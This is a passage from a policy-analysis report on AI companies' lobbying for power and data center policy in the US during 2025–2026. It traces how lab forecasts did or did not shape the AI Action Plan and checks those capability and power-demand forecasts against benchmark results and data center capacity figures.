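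DOE originally wanted the first sites to be operating by the end of 2027. By Anthropic's estimate of construction times, a developer could break ground as late as mid-2026 and still meet that date. The developer would also need a power supply by then, which a federal lease does not provide. Idaho, Oak Ridge and Savannah River are outside the six regions covered by FERC's June orders, so developers there would have to negotiate with local utilities under the old arrangements.

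Similarly, neither the new NEPA exclusions nor the Commerce Department financing called for in the July order gives a data center a place in the queue for grid connection.

### Household bills and the companies' promises

As utility bills became a political problem, the companies offered to pay more. Anthropic promised in February 2026 to cover the full cost of grid upgrades for its data centers, and OpenAI and Microsoft made similar promises. In March, seven technology companies signed a broader pledge, which the administration calls the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. When FERC issued its orders in June, the Department of Energy (2026) said the orders would help carry out that pledge.

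Anthropic offered to do voluntarily what DOE had proposed requiring four months earlier. The promise still has some value because it could apply immediately and in places FERC's orders do not cover. It is also fairly cheap for an AI company. If a 1-gigawatt site costs about $50 billion, $1 billion of grid upgrades would add only 2 percent, and a developer could easily lose more than that by leaving expensive chips idle while waiting for power.

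Brancucci and colleagues' estimates for PJM showed that grid upgrades are only part of what a data center costs other customers. A company could pay for every line and substation it needed and still raise other customers' bills by pushing up the price of electricity. To prevent that, it would also have to pay for new power plants or use less electricity when supplies were tight.

Voters still sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure about them on November 3, 2026. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states that would restrict construction, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Opponents worried about water and air pollution as well as electricity bills, so a promise to pay for transmission lines could address only some of their objections.

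The votes also showed a weakness in the federal approach. FERC can shorten a grid connection study, and DOE can offer a site in Idaho, but neither can make a town approve a data center on private land. Anthropic's proposal to use federal land would avoid that problem for a few training sites, but not for most of the sites needed for inference.

Two days after the vote, OpenAI promised to cover power costs at its own future campuses. It had probably prepared this earlier, but it was clearly responding to the same complaints. In 2025 OpenAI had mostly asked officials to remove obstacles to construction, and now it was also proposing rules to protect residents.

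The dispute over electric bills had less effect on how the companies used AI timelines. Anthropic had dropped its 2026–27 forecast from its main energy proposals seven months before it promised to pay for grid upgrades, and OpenAI's infrastructure papers had never included a date for AGI. A forecast of powerful AI would not have helped much with households worried about their bills anyway, since they have little reason to pay more because the technology might arrive sooner.

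## Did the labs' timelines persuade officials, or did other reasons suffice?

AI companies probably helped shape the energy section of the July 2025 AI Action Plan, but there is little evidence that their forecasts of advanced AI persuaded the officials who approved it. Those officials wanted more power plants and a lead over China before the companies submitted their filings in March 2025. The plan's main drafter expected AI to become very capable soon, but he thought most of Washington did not. Anthropic also used its forecast to ask for chip export controls, government testing of models and better security at AI companies. The administration was less receptive to several of those requests than to the ones on energy.

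### How the companies' ideas reached the plan

Dean Ball, then an adviser at the White House science office (OSTP), wrote most of the plan. After leaving government, he said in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan* that a few of the 10,000 public comments were extremely useful. His example was data center power, where specific, practical comments helped get him "up to speed." He did not name the commenters, so they could have been from Anthropic, a utility or a think tank. He also said he had done most of the research behind the plan before joining the White House.

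By late April 2025, about six weeks after the comment deadline, Ball's draft was roughly 75 percent similar to the published version. He spent most of the remaining time reviewing it with agencies. Anthropic did not publish *Build AI in America* until July, so officials who wanted its views in April would have had to rely on private conversations or on the March filing, which covers energy in about a page.

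Private conversations did matter. Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, told Statecraft (2025) that Ball was exceptionally well connected in Silicon Valley and gave people there "a great avenue" for their ideas, which ended up in the plan. Kratsios himself was a managing director at Scale AI, a data management company, between his two periods in the White House, according to Tech Policy Press (2025). Ball later announced in Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* that he would build a policy team at OpenAI, but he took that job about a year after the plan came out, so it is weak evidence about how he wrote the plan.

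The Energy Department had its own contacts with the companies. On February 28, 2025, six days before Anthropic answered the RFI, Energy Secretary Chris Wright toured Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Scientists from nine national laboratories tried out AI models that day at an event with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Oak Ridge's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit*.

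Access like this can change policy without anyone mentioning AGI. In CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025), a public interview a week after the plan's release, Kratsios recalled asking an executive helping to build the Stargate site in Texas what his biggest problem was. The executive said he could not find enough electricians and was flying them in from more than 40 states. An official who hears that has a good reason to support apprenticeships, whether or not he expects powerful AI in 2027.

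Ball's account also shows why a match between a lab's request and the plan doesn't necessarily mean the request influenced it. Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted federal land for data centers, and the White House agreed to offer it, but that option already existed. Ball, who drafted the plan, said he deliberately gave federal land less emphasis than Biden did, and thought it should get about 10 percent of the attention. He did not think land was holding construction back, and he worried about the conditions the government might add to a lease.

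Some of the shared language originated with the government. Anthropic opened its March filing by supporting OSTP's effort to strengthen "America's dominance and leadership" in AI, echoing Trump's January order.

### Two races with China

In June 2025, Beall (2025) told a House committee that the United States was in two AI races with China, a familiar contest for commercial, military and geopolitical advantage and a race toward superintelligence. He thought the second got less attention because nothing like it had happened before. An official can accept the rivalry argument because of the first race alone, without expecting AGI soon.

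Doug Burgum, now the interior secretary, was talking about the AI race with China before OSTP had asked for comments. At his confirmation hearing on January 16, 2025, he told senators, "Without baseload we're going to lose the AI arms race to China," according to *Trump's interior secretary pick Doug Burgum* (Brown, McDermott and Dura, 2025). Burgum wanted more baseload plants, including coal. He later called losing the AI race the biggest "existential threat" to the country, according to the Washington Examiner's *Losing AI race to China is a bigger threat than global warming*.

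Trump had promised to expand fossil fuels during the campaign. AI gave Burgum another argument for a policy the administration would probably have pursued anyway, and that argument works just as well if AGI is decades away.

Wright came closer to a forecast when he said during the Oak Ridge visit that AI was "hitting critical mass" and would change the world "in the next several years." He said this before Anthropic filed, but he was appearing with OpenAI's president, so someone at a lab may have influenced him. "Several years" would fit both Anthropic's forecast and much later ones. Wright's main theme was competition. He called for a second Manhattan Project, and earlier that week had described AI as a "great power competition," according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Emphasizes Importance of AI Leadership, Nuclear Modernization* (2025).

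In the CSIS interview, Gregory Allen pointed out that the country might add tens or even hundreds of gigawatts, and asked Kratsios how he would know whether it was moving fast enough. Kratsios said he would probably track the time between a developer's first application and the start of construction. If he had accepted Anthropic's March argument, he could have given a target of 50 gigawatts by 2027. The measure he chose doesn't require an estimate of how much power AI needs or when.

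Kratsios also tended to think in longer time spans. In October 2025 he told Statecraft that he did not want to wake up in 20 years wishing he had done more to keep the United States ahead. In May 2026, in the Milken Institute's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director Michael Kratsios* (2026), he said his main priority was American leadership in emerging technology.

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, was openly skeptical about AGI. On August 9, 2025, less than three weeks after the Action Plan came out with his signature on its introduction, he posted a statement calling AGI "overhyped". He argued that a rapid take-off, in which one model improves itself so quickly that no competitor can catch up, was not happening. His evidence was that the leading models had similar scores, that companies kept overtaking one another, and that models were becoming more specialized. Axios'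 *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported the statement, and Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprinted it in full.

Sacks's evidence does not rule out Anthropic's forecast, because several companies could build powerful AI at about the same time. He also said the situation could change. In the same statement, he wrote that competition among five American companies "helps America win the AI race." He plainly believed in a race with China, even though he doubted that AGI was near.

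### The drafter who expected more

Ball's own views are the best evidence that AI forecasts influenced the plan. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, he said he had expected AI models with "scary cyber capabilities" by late 2025 or early 2026, and dangerous biological capabilities soon after, but that Washington "wasn't living in that world" when he was writing. He therefore wrote the plan to suit officials' views at the time, hoping they would read it differently once they took AGI more seriously.

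Ball gave the example of the plan's brief passage on military access to the country's data centers during a national emergency. He compared the idea to the work of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had predicted that AGI could arrive by 2027. Ball said he had made it sound mundane enough that few readers noticed.

So a forecast may have affected the plan even though most of the officials who approved the plan did not share that forecast. Any effect on the energy section, which has no capacity target or date, is harder to find. Ball also told Statecraft that the president's objective for the plan was simply to "achieve American AI dominance." He wished he had been more explicit about AI agents that could do many kinds of work.

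### Trump's change of tone

Trump's best-known remarks on advanced AI came more than a year after the plan. On September 14, 2026, he called himself "the Hoax Buster" and dismissed the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world, according to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026). ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reported that he also complained of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers.

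On October 4, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Trump had met the leaders of the largest AI companies the week before, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reports that he described AI as bigger than the Industrial Revolution and the internet but did not say what powers the group would have. In early November, he told Reuters that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. Later that month, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation."

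The October meeting may have softened Trump's tone, although public warnings about AI were also increasing at the time. The change was mostly about whether AI's risks needed managing. The September posts do not show that he rejected the companies' timelines, because a person can expect extremely powerful AI within a year and still think the danger is a hoax. But the posts make it unlikely that he had accepted Anthropic's whole argument, which held that the same systems would be both valuable and dangerous. His reason for building quickly, to keep the United States ahead of other countries, hardly changed between January 2025 and November 2026.

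### What happened to Anthropic's other requests

It is hard to tell from energy policy whether a forecast influenced officials, because so many people wanted faster permits for other reasons. Anthropic's March filing also contains requests that depend more on how powerful AI will be and how soon. If officials had accepted the forecast, they should have had strong reasons to act on these requests too.

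| Anthropic's request, March 2025 | What the administration did |
|---|---|
| Stop sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China | Restricted sales in April 2025, then reversed the decision in July |
| Review more of the smaller chip orders from countries with a smuggling risk | Withdrew the Biden rule that set the threshold |
| Strengthen enforcement of export controls | Supported this in the Action Plan |
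| Keep the AI Safety Institute | Kept it under a new name, with more emphasis on standards |
| Develop national security tests for powerful models | Supported this in the plan; began a largely classified testing program in 2026 |
| Make the study of foreign AI a top intelligence priority | Told intelligence agencies to monitor Chinese AI labs |
| Write security standards for AI computing clusters | Focused on data centers that serve defense and intelligence agencies |

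Nvidia designed the H20 for sale in China under American export rules. Anthropic wanted to stop those sales because the chip is good at inference, which developers also use heavily to train reasoning models. In its July response to the plan, Anthropic said Huawei made chips with more raw computing power, but no Chinese chip matched the H20's memory bandwidth, or how fast it can move data. The company called the administration's reversal a wasted opportunity to extend America's lead.

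In the CSIS interview, Kratsios replied to this kind of criticism by saying that Nvidia would still need a license for each sale and that the most advanced chips remained off limits. Ball described the case for selling, which he associated with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. On this view, if Chinese companies depend on American chips, they have less reason to buy from Chinese manufacturers, which might otherwise grow large enough to undercut American companies around the world. Ball thought this was a reasonable strategy if the government set clear limits on the number and quality of chips China could buy.

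Timelines matter a great deal to that disagreement. Keeping China dependent on American chips would benefit the US slowly, over the years it would take Chinese manufacturers to catch up. An official who expected powerful AI in early 2027 would have cared more about how much computing power Chinese labs could get in the next 18 months. The July decision therefore fits a long commercial contest better than a short race to build one decisive system. It also fits Kratsios's idea of winning, which was to have the rest of the world use American chips, models and applications.

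The reversal has other possible explanations. Nvidia wanted the sales, and Jones reported that Nvidia and Microsoft disagreed with Anthropic on export controls. Large technology companies did not disagree in this way about permits. Trump may also have wanted better relations with China. Ball told 80,000 Hours that Trump might be "the most dovish president on China" for quite some time. Cost is a less convincing explanation, because refusing a license costs the government almost nothing. The government has since both loosened and tightened its chip rules, so the H20 decision is better evidence of what officials thought in 2025 than of what they think now.

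Anthropic did better on testing. It had asked the administration to preserve the AI Safety Institute, a Biden-era body in the Commerce Department that tested advanced models. Officials renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the plan confirmed that it would evaluate models for national security risks. Anthropic praised this but was disappointed that the plan did not do more to make developers report publicly on their own safety tests.

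Kratsios supported government tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, but told CSIS that the tests must not become the "dominant driving force" of AI policy. He accused the Biden administration of obsessing over existential risk. Sacks went further, blaming public dislike of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex," according to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). Ideology probably explains much of the resistance to mandatory rules. Ball said there was little room inside the administration to discuss AI governance when he was writing the plan.

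Officials took testing much more seriously in 2026, after Anthropic developed Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. A forecast of such models had not persuaded them to do so. Ball said that cabinet-level officials were "very reactive" and had responded to Mythos without consulting the plan. An executive order set up voluntary testing up to 30 days before a model's release, with intelligence agencies in charge and most details classified.

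In March 2025 Anthropic had also suggested export restrictions on the weights of certain models (the numbers a model learns in training). The administration went much further in June 2026, when it imposed export controls on Anthropic's own most advanced models, with about 90 minutes' notice by Ball's account. Anthropic had to withdraw the models for nearly three weeks.

**Laboratory security.** Anthropic wanted intelligence agencies to share threat information with AI companies. It also wanted faster security clearances for the companies' staff and new standards to protect models from theft. The plan included a center for sharing information about AI security threats and called for closer monitoring of Chinese labs. Ball told Statecraft that the plan's proposals on high-security data centers applied to sites under contract to defense or intelligence agencies. They did not regulate private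 data centers, where companies train most of their models.

Cooperation also depended on politics. By mid-2026 the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Defense Department, had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and was ending its contracts with the company. According to Ball, the National Security Agency kept using Anthropic's models.

Several of the labs' successful requests had other supporters. Just Security found that most of the organizations it reviewed wanted to strengthen the office that enforces export controls, and that the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, also wanted to keep the AI Safety Institute. The administration mostly acted when a request cost little, was popular with industry or was useful against China. It was least willing to act when doing so would reduce an American company's sales or impose new rules on it. Officials could have made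 these choices without any view about when powerful AI will arrive.

### Were the forecasts self-serving?

Companies that ask for public help have a reason to describe their technology as powerful and imminent. Faster permits, federal loans and tax credits are valuable to an AI developer even if AGI never arrives. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that the promise of AGI "just over the horizon" skews debates about AI's effects on society. If people expect a technology to transform everything soon, questions about who pays for it or who lives beside the data center can seem minor.

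Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, made a different complaint in an April talk, *The White House AI Action Plan* (Brakel, 2025). He accused companies including Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Microsoft of distracting officials with minor issues, presenting regulation as surrender to China, and trying to override state laws. He wanted people who work on AI to insist that the companies' lobbying match the companies' public statements about safety.

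Brakel's point about China applies to the energy filings better than AI Now's point about AGI does. OpenAI based its case on China, and Anthropic left its forecast out of the July report, so neither had to exaggerate how soon AGI would arrive to ask for help with power.

Anthropic's defenders can point out that it published the forecast before it had an Action Plan to influence. Dario Amodei's essay came out in October 2024, before Trump's election and five months before the filing. At the end of August 2025 Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, still thought powerful AI could be ready to build by the end of 2026. Such a near-term forecast risks a company's reputation because people can soon check it. But a bold forecast can attract investors and employees as well as officials, and the wording "as soon as" gives the forecaster some protection if the date passes.

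A better defense is that Anthropic also asked for rules that would bind it. It wrote in March 2025 that if evidence showed critical national security risks, "developers like Anthropic" should have to test their systems for those risks. In May 2025 it voluntarily added protections to Claude Opus 4 against misuse for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and it later supported mandatory public reporting on safety. A company that only wanted subsidies would have had little reason to do any of this.

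These rules would have burdened Anthropic less than it might seem. Jones noted that mandatory testing would not change much for a company that already submitted its models voluntarily, and a competitor with weaker procedures would have had to change more. Limits on chip sales would also have held back Anthropic's Chinese rivals. Anthropic did not offer to make its energy requests depend on the forecast, for example by giving up federal support if AI progress slowed.

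Members of the administration were suspicious for their own reasons, so if Anthropic chose its forecast to please them, it failed. Stan (2026) reports in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* that Trump asked why the heads of AI companies would ever want regulation. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI," comparing his proposals to the state offices that issue driver's licenses.

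## Have the forecasts of AI capability and power demand held up?

Anthropic's forecast of what AI could do has held up better than its forecast of how much power a training run would need. By December 2026, AI systems had solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics and could work for days without help. They still failed at most complete research projects in physics, and often at office work and robot control. By then, the largest AI data center had about 1 gigawatt (GW) of computing equipment. Anthropic expected a single training run to need 5 GW in 2028, and the biggest site under construction would have about half of that. But total American capacity for AI could plausibly reach 50 GW around the date Anthropic gave.

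It is too early to call the capability forecast wrong. The forecast in Anthropic's filing would still be correct if a system met the whole definition in December 2027. The company's website gives a firmer date of late 2026 or early 2027, and that period ends in only a few months.

### Matching Nobel Prize winners

Anthropic expected powerful AI to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering. The last three have no Nobel Prize, so the fairest comparison is with leading researchers in each field.

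AI meets that standard in mathematics. *TheoPhysEval* notes that AI agents have solved important open problems, including the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026). Some of the people prompting the agents had no formal mathematical expertise. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. An internal OpenAI model then disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, in papers dated December 4 (GeekRadar, *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*, 2026).

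In computer science, AI is stronger in theory than in everyday programming. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes an AI-generated proof that settled how quickly a computer can multiply very large matrices, a question researchers had worked on for decades. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) grades changes to software by whether its maintainers would accept them. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent, the best result in Cognition's own comparison.

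Two physics tests from late 2026 show the limits of AI capability. Chandra and colleagues collected 50 unpublished calculations from working physicists. Each would typically take a world expert a day or less, and an expert in a neighboring specialty much longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working alone with web search and its own programs, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3. It still got 92 percent right without web search, so it had evidently learned much of the literature in training.

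*FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 56 whole projects based on the contributing physicists' own research, with instructions like those a senior scientist might give at the start of a project. Agents had to read the literature, choose a method, do the work and write a paper. An attempt passed only if its numbers matched the reference values and its paper met every requirement that the task's author considered essential. Each model made 168 attempts, three per task, and no model passed more than 46 (27 percent).

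That is still impressive, because the original projects had taken about 270 days on average. But physicists who read GPT-6 Astra's attempts found that the main problems were insufficiently rigorous reasoning and a lack of expert intuition, not gaps in knowledge. Chandra and colleagues give a similar explanation for why AI agents had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics on their own. Physicists have to construct a theory, decide what to ask of it, turn the question into a calculation and then do the calculation, and AI is best at the last step.

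The evidence for biology is weaker. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 37 percent on GeneBench Pro, up from 32 percent for the company's previous leading model. Both models scored 60 percent on LifeSciBench. These gains are much smaller than in mathematics, and without scores for human experts, the results don't show how the model compares with a leading biologist. In engineering, the model scored 96 percent on BenchCAD, a design test that covers only a small part of an engineer's work.

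AI has therefore partly met this condition. It outperforms the best people on many well-defined problems, but no one has shown that it matches them at choosing problems and carrying out research across most disciplines.

### Using a computer

AI systems can now operate ordinary software with a mouse and keyboard, which covers much of what Anthropic meant by using every digital interface. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use test that gives partial credit, and took about 40 minutes per task. It scored 92.7 percent on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find the right item on a screen.

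The model did worse on longer office work. It scored 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists under professional tasks, up from its predecessor's 18.1 percent. An employee who completed that share of assignments would still need constant checking.

Anthropic specified only the "ability to navigate" these interfaces, not how reliably AI must do so. AI has mostly met this condition if it is read literally, but only partly if the system has to work like a capable employee.

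### Working alone for days

Anthropic expected powerful AI to work through complex tasks for "hours, days, or even weeks," and to ask for help when needed. The forecast has held up for tasks that take hours. Harvard Gazette (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model ran for 12 hours to prove a physics result that another model had proposed. Four physicists then spent a week checking the proof and turning it into a paper.

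The Navier–Stokes result extends this to days. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents, which found the solution in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The agents worked on one precisely stated problem, which is easier to leave unattended than a project whose goals keep changing.

There is less evidence that AI can work independently on projects that last weeks. In *Vibe physics*, Schwartz (2026) describes supervising Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, through a physics calculation that took two weeks instead of the usual year, but the paper went through more than 110 drafts under a professor's guidance. On FrontierPhysics, which comes closer to testing independent work on a long project, the failure rate was at least 73 percent.

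Models have improved at asking for help. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra can ask a question while continuing work that doesn't depend on the answer, and it waits for a reply before making important decisions. AI has met this condition for tasks lasting hours and some lasting days, but not for weeks of general work.

### Controlling physical equipment

Anthropic's last condition was control of laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools. General-purpose models can do some of this. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis tested language models on ten tasks using a simulated humanoid robot. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

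A simulation leaves out worn parts, bad lighting and people who walk in front of the robot. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports a trial on real Mercedes-Benz production lines, where a humanoid picked and packed car parts with 96 percent success. But the trial covered a narrow job and used models that Google built for robots.

For laboratories, You and colleagues cite recent systems that can interact with scientific instruments, but their own test does not measure how well those systems do this. AI can clearly send commands to machines, but a biologist could not yet hand over a laboratory to it, so this condition is also partly met.

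### What Amodei said about timing in 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, kept to a short timeline in early 2026 but hedged it more. In his January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that powerful AI could be "as little as 1–2 years away" or considerably further out. He asked readers to imagine 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported his warning that such an event might be the most serious national security threat in a century.

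A month later, Amodei predicted powerful AI in one to three years and said it was nearly certain by 2035, according to a summary of Patel (2026), *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Lockwood, who collects such predictions, quotes another 2026 remark in which Amodei expected powerful AI in "much less than 5 years." Amodei added that it might take one to five years to spread into office jobs.

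The earliest date had moved only slightly, from late 2026 to early 2027, but the latest had moved to February 2029, three years from February 2026. That is just after the end of the administration during which Anthropic had said the technology would arrive. The wider range also leaves more time for sites that open in 2028 to help train the first powerful system.

### The largest sites

Announcements are a poor guide to how much power AI companies can use. BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) found that the pipeline of announced US data centers had grown by 101 GW in about seven months. Companies that had never built a data center proposed 52 of the 100 largest projects.

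Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is more useful because it separates operating capacity from planned capacity and lists planned sites only once construction has started. It uses satellite images, permits and company statements to estimate IT power. The table combines its lists of the three largest operating sites and the five largest planned ones.

| Site | Operating, November 2026 | When complete | Expected completion |
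|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW | 2028 |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 946 MW | 1,531 MW | 2027 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | Below the top five | Not listed |
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | Below the top three | 2,263 MW | 2028 |
| OpenAI Stargate New Mexico | Below the top three | 1,750 MW | 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion | Below the top three | 1,632 MW | 2028 |

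These figures leave out cooling and other overhead, for which Epoch AI usually adds 20 percent at the biggest cloud companies' data centers and 40 percent at others. With overhead included, Colossus 2 would need about 2.1 GW when it is finished in 2027. Anthropic's forecast of a 2 GW data center that year therefore looks about right, although SpaceXAI is building Colossus 2.

The forecast of a 5 GW site in 2028 looks much too high. Fairwater Wisconsin would need about 2.7 GW, including overhead. The five largest planned sites together would need roughly 11 to 13 GW, about half of the 20 to 25 GW that Anthropic expected a handful of companies to need for their largest training runs.

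A developer could still build a bigger site. Epoch AI found that the power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and at that pace it would pass 5 GW in the autumn of 2028. But the same trend implies a site of about 3.6 GW by the spring of 2028, well above Fairwater Wisconsin's capacity. Anthropic estimates that construction takes 18 to 24 months, so a developer would have to start on a 5 GW site almost immediately to finish it by the end of 2028.

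### The largest training runs

Companies use their data centers to run experiments and serve customers as well as to train models, so a 2 GW data center does not imply a 2 GW training run. Developers rarely publish how much power a training run uses, so outsiders have to estimate it from trends.

Ostrovsky (2026) writes in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that the power needed to train a leading model has roughly doubled each year. At that rate, the 100 to 150 megawatts that EPRI estimated for 2025 would grow to 400 to 600 megawatts in 2027.

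A different Epoch AI projection is higher. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest run in two years could use chips equivalent to 2.5 million of Nvidia's H100s, a common unit of computing power. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million at the end of 2025 and 1.9 GW to power them, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). At that ratio, 2.5 million would need 2.7 GW, or about 1.4 GW if chips became 40 percent more efficient each year.

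Both estimates are below Anthropic's forecast of 2 GW for 2027, and far below the 5 GW it forecast for that year in its March 2025 filing. Anthropic might still reach 2 GW by linking several sites. In March it described "networked computing clusters," which allowed for several sites, but in July it wrote of a single 5 GW data center.

### The national total

Anthropic's estimate of total demand has held up better. Epoch AI calculated that all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW. It multiplied the number of each type of chip by that chip's maximum rated power, then multiplied the result by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and other equipment.

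The American share of that total is uncertain. The Ghana Report's *Forget GDP. Meet GDI* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power, which would give about 22 GW. A share of half would give 15 GW. Both figures are at least three times the 5 GW that EPRI and Epoch AI had earlier given for American AI in 2025. The world total is also well above RAND's forecast for the end of that year.

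Some of this capacity may not have been operating, because Epoch AI counted chips that manufacturers had sold, including any still waiting for a building or a grid connection. Running 30 GW for a whole year would take 263 terawatt-hours. That is more than half of the 485 terawatt-hours that all data centers worldwide used in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, so AI's actual consumption must have been much lower.

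Smith and colleagues estimate from equipment shipments and assumed power draw that US data centers used 192 terawatt-hours in 2024, an average of 22 GW for AI and all other uses. Their report, like the laboratory's earlier one, assumes that average use is about half of capacity. Anthropic's 50 GW was a forecast of capacity, so it should be compared with estimates of capacity, which are higher than those of average use.

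The outlook for 2028 depends on which growth forecast is right. Ostrovsky writes that American AI data centers could demand 100 GW by the end of the decade if current trends continue. If demand grew at a constant annual rate from 15–22 GW at the end of 2025 to 100 GW at the end of 2030, it would reach 47 to 55 GW at the end of 2028, close to what Anthropic forecast.

BloombergNEF expects the US to have 118 GW of data centers of all kinds in 2030, with AI making up more than half of that capacity. If AI's share were just over half, it would come to about 60 GW, and AI would have passed 50 GW only around 2030. But this forecast was 52 percent higher than the one BloombergNEF had published seven months earlier, so the estimates are still moving toward Anthropic's.

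The US is very unlikely to meet Anthropic's original target of 50 additional GW by 2027. If the count starts from about 5 GW in early 2025, the country would have to add another 33 to 40 GW over 2026 and 2027. BloombergNEF estimates that the grid has never connected more than 10 GW of new data center demand in a year.

OpenAI's progress toward its planned 10 GW also depends on whether planned or operating capacity is counted. In October 2025 Lehane wrote that the company's Stargate sites had nearly 7 GW of "planned capacity" and that it would secure sites and investment for the full 10 GW by the end of the year. Epoch AI reported that by April 2026 only 0.3 GW was operating, at Abilene, Texas, with six more US sites under construction. Abilene alone had grown to about 0.8 GW by November. Epoch AI expects Stargate to exceed 9 GW by 2029, so OpenAI may come close to operating 10 GW about four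 years after announcing that it had nearly secured that capacity.

### More capability from smaller sites

Judged by single training sites, AI capability seems to have arrived with less power than forecast. The models that solved famous mathematical problems in 2026 came from companies whose biggest sites were around 1 GW or smaller. Epoch AI found that OpenAI divided its 1.9 GW about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025. Ostrovsky reports that final training runs make up less than a quarter of the computing that companies use for research and development. If that held for OpenAI, its final runs averaged less than about 0.25 GW over the year, though a run could draw more while it lasted.

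Large amounts of power were still useful. OpenAI's capacity roughly tripled during 2024, from 0.2 to 0.6 GW, and tripled again during 2025, to 1.9 GW. Its computing power grew even faster, about 17-fold in two years. OpenAI used much of that computing power for experiments and for running many copies of finished models, as it did on the Navier–Stokes problem. Anthropic had expected a few very large training runs to account for 20 to 25 GW of the total it forecast for 2028, and inference for much of the rest. If training runs stay smaller, other uses would have to make up the difference for the forecast to hold.

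Much of the power also went to companies other than OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. Epoch AI's estimates for those five add up to about 6.1 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. At OpenAI's ratio of power to H100 equivalents, that is less than 7 GW out of 30 GW worldwide. The national total could therefore reach 50 GW on time even if no company used 5 GW for a single training run.

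Computing has grown faster than power partly because chips have improved. Epoch AI found that the record for computing at a single site has doubled every seven months, while the record for power has doubled every ten. Each gigawatt therefore supports roughly 40 percent more computing every year. EPRI had assumed that chips would improve at about this rate.

### Has a lack of power delayed AI?

Delays in getting power have slowed data center construction, but it is harder to tell whether they have slowed AI progress. Ostrovsky reports that grid connections have been a bottleneck and that companies have built gas plants on site to get around it. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* modeled investment decisions and found that the time it takes to get power matters most. The IEA judges that bottlenecks have made the fastest near-term growth scenarios less likely.

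Electricity is only one of those bottlenecks. The IEA also lists shortages of turbines, capital and the memory used in AI chips, and it expects the memory shortage to last at least until the end of 2027. A company that received its chips late could not have used extra power. An August 2026 case study of Anthropic in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in computing.

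On-site gas helps less than the announcements suggest. Satellite images show land clearing or construction at only about a fifth of the American projects the IEA tracks. Developers also have to build 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than a data center needs, to cover breakdowns and sudden changes in demand. BloombergNEF expects that by 2033 energy constraints will leave the United States with 63 GW less data center capacity than chip sales would otherwise support.

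Other analysts are more optimistic. Ostrovsky thinks the American power supply will probably keep up with demand, because electricity costs little compared with chips and companies can afford it. xAI, now part of SpaceXAI, brought a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days using gas turbines, although Ostrovsky adds that nitrogen dioxide pollution rose in nearby parts of Memphis.

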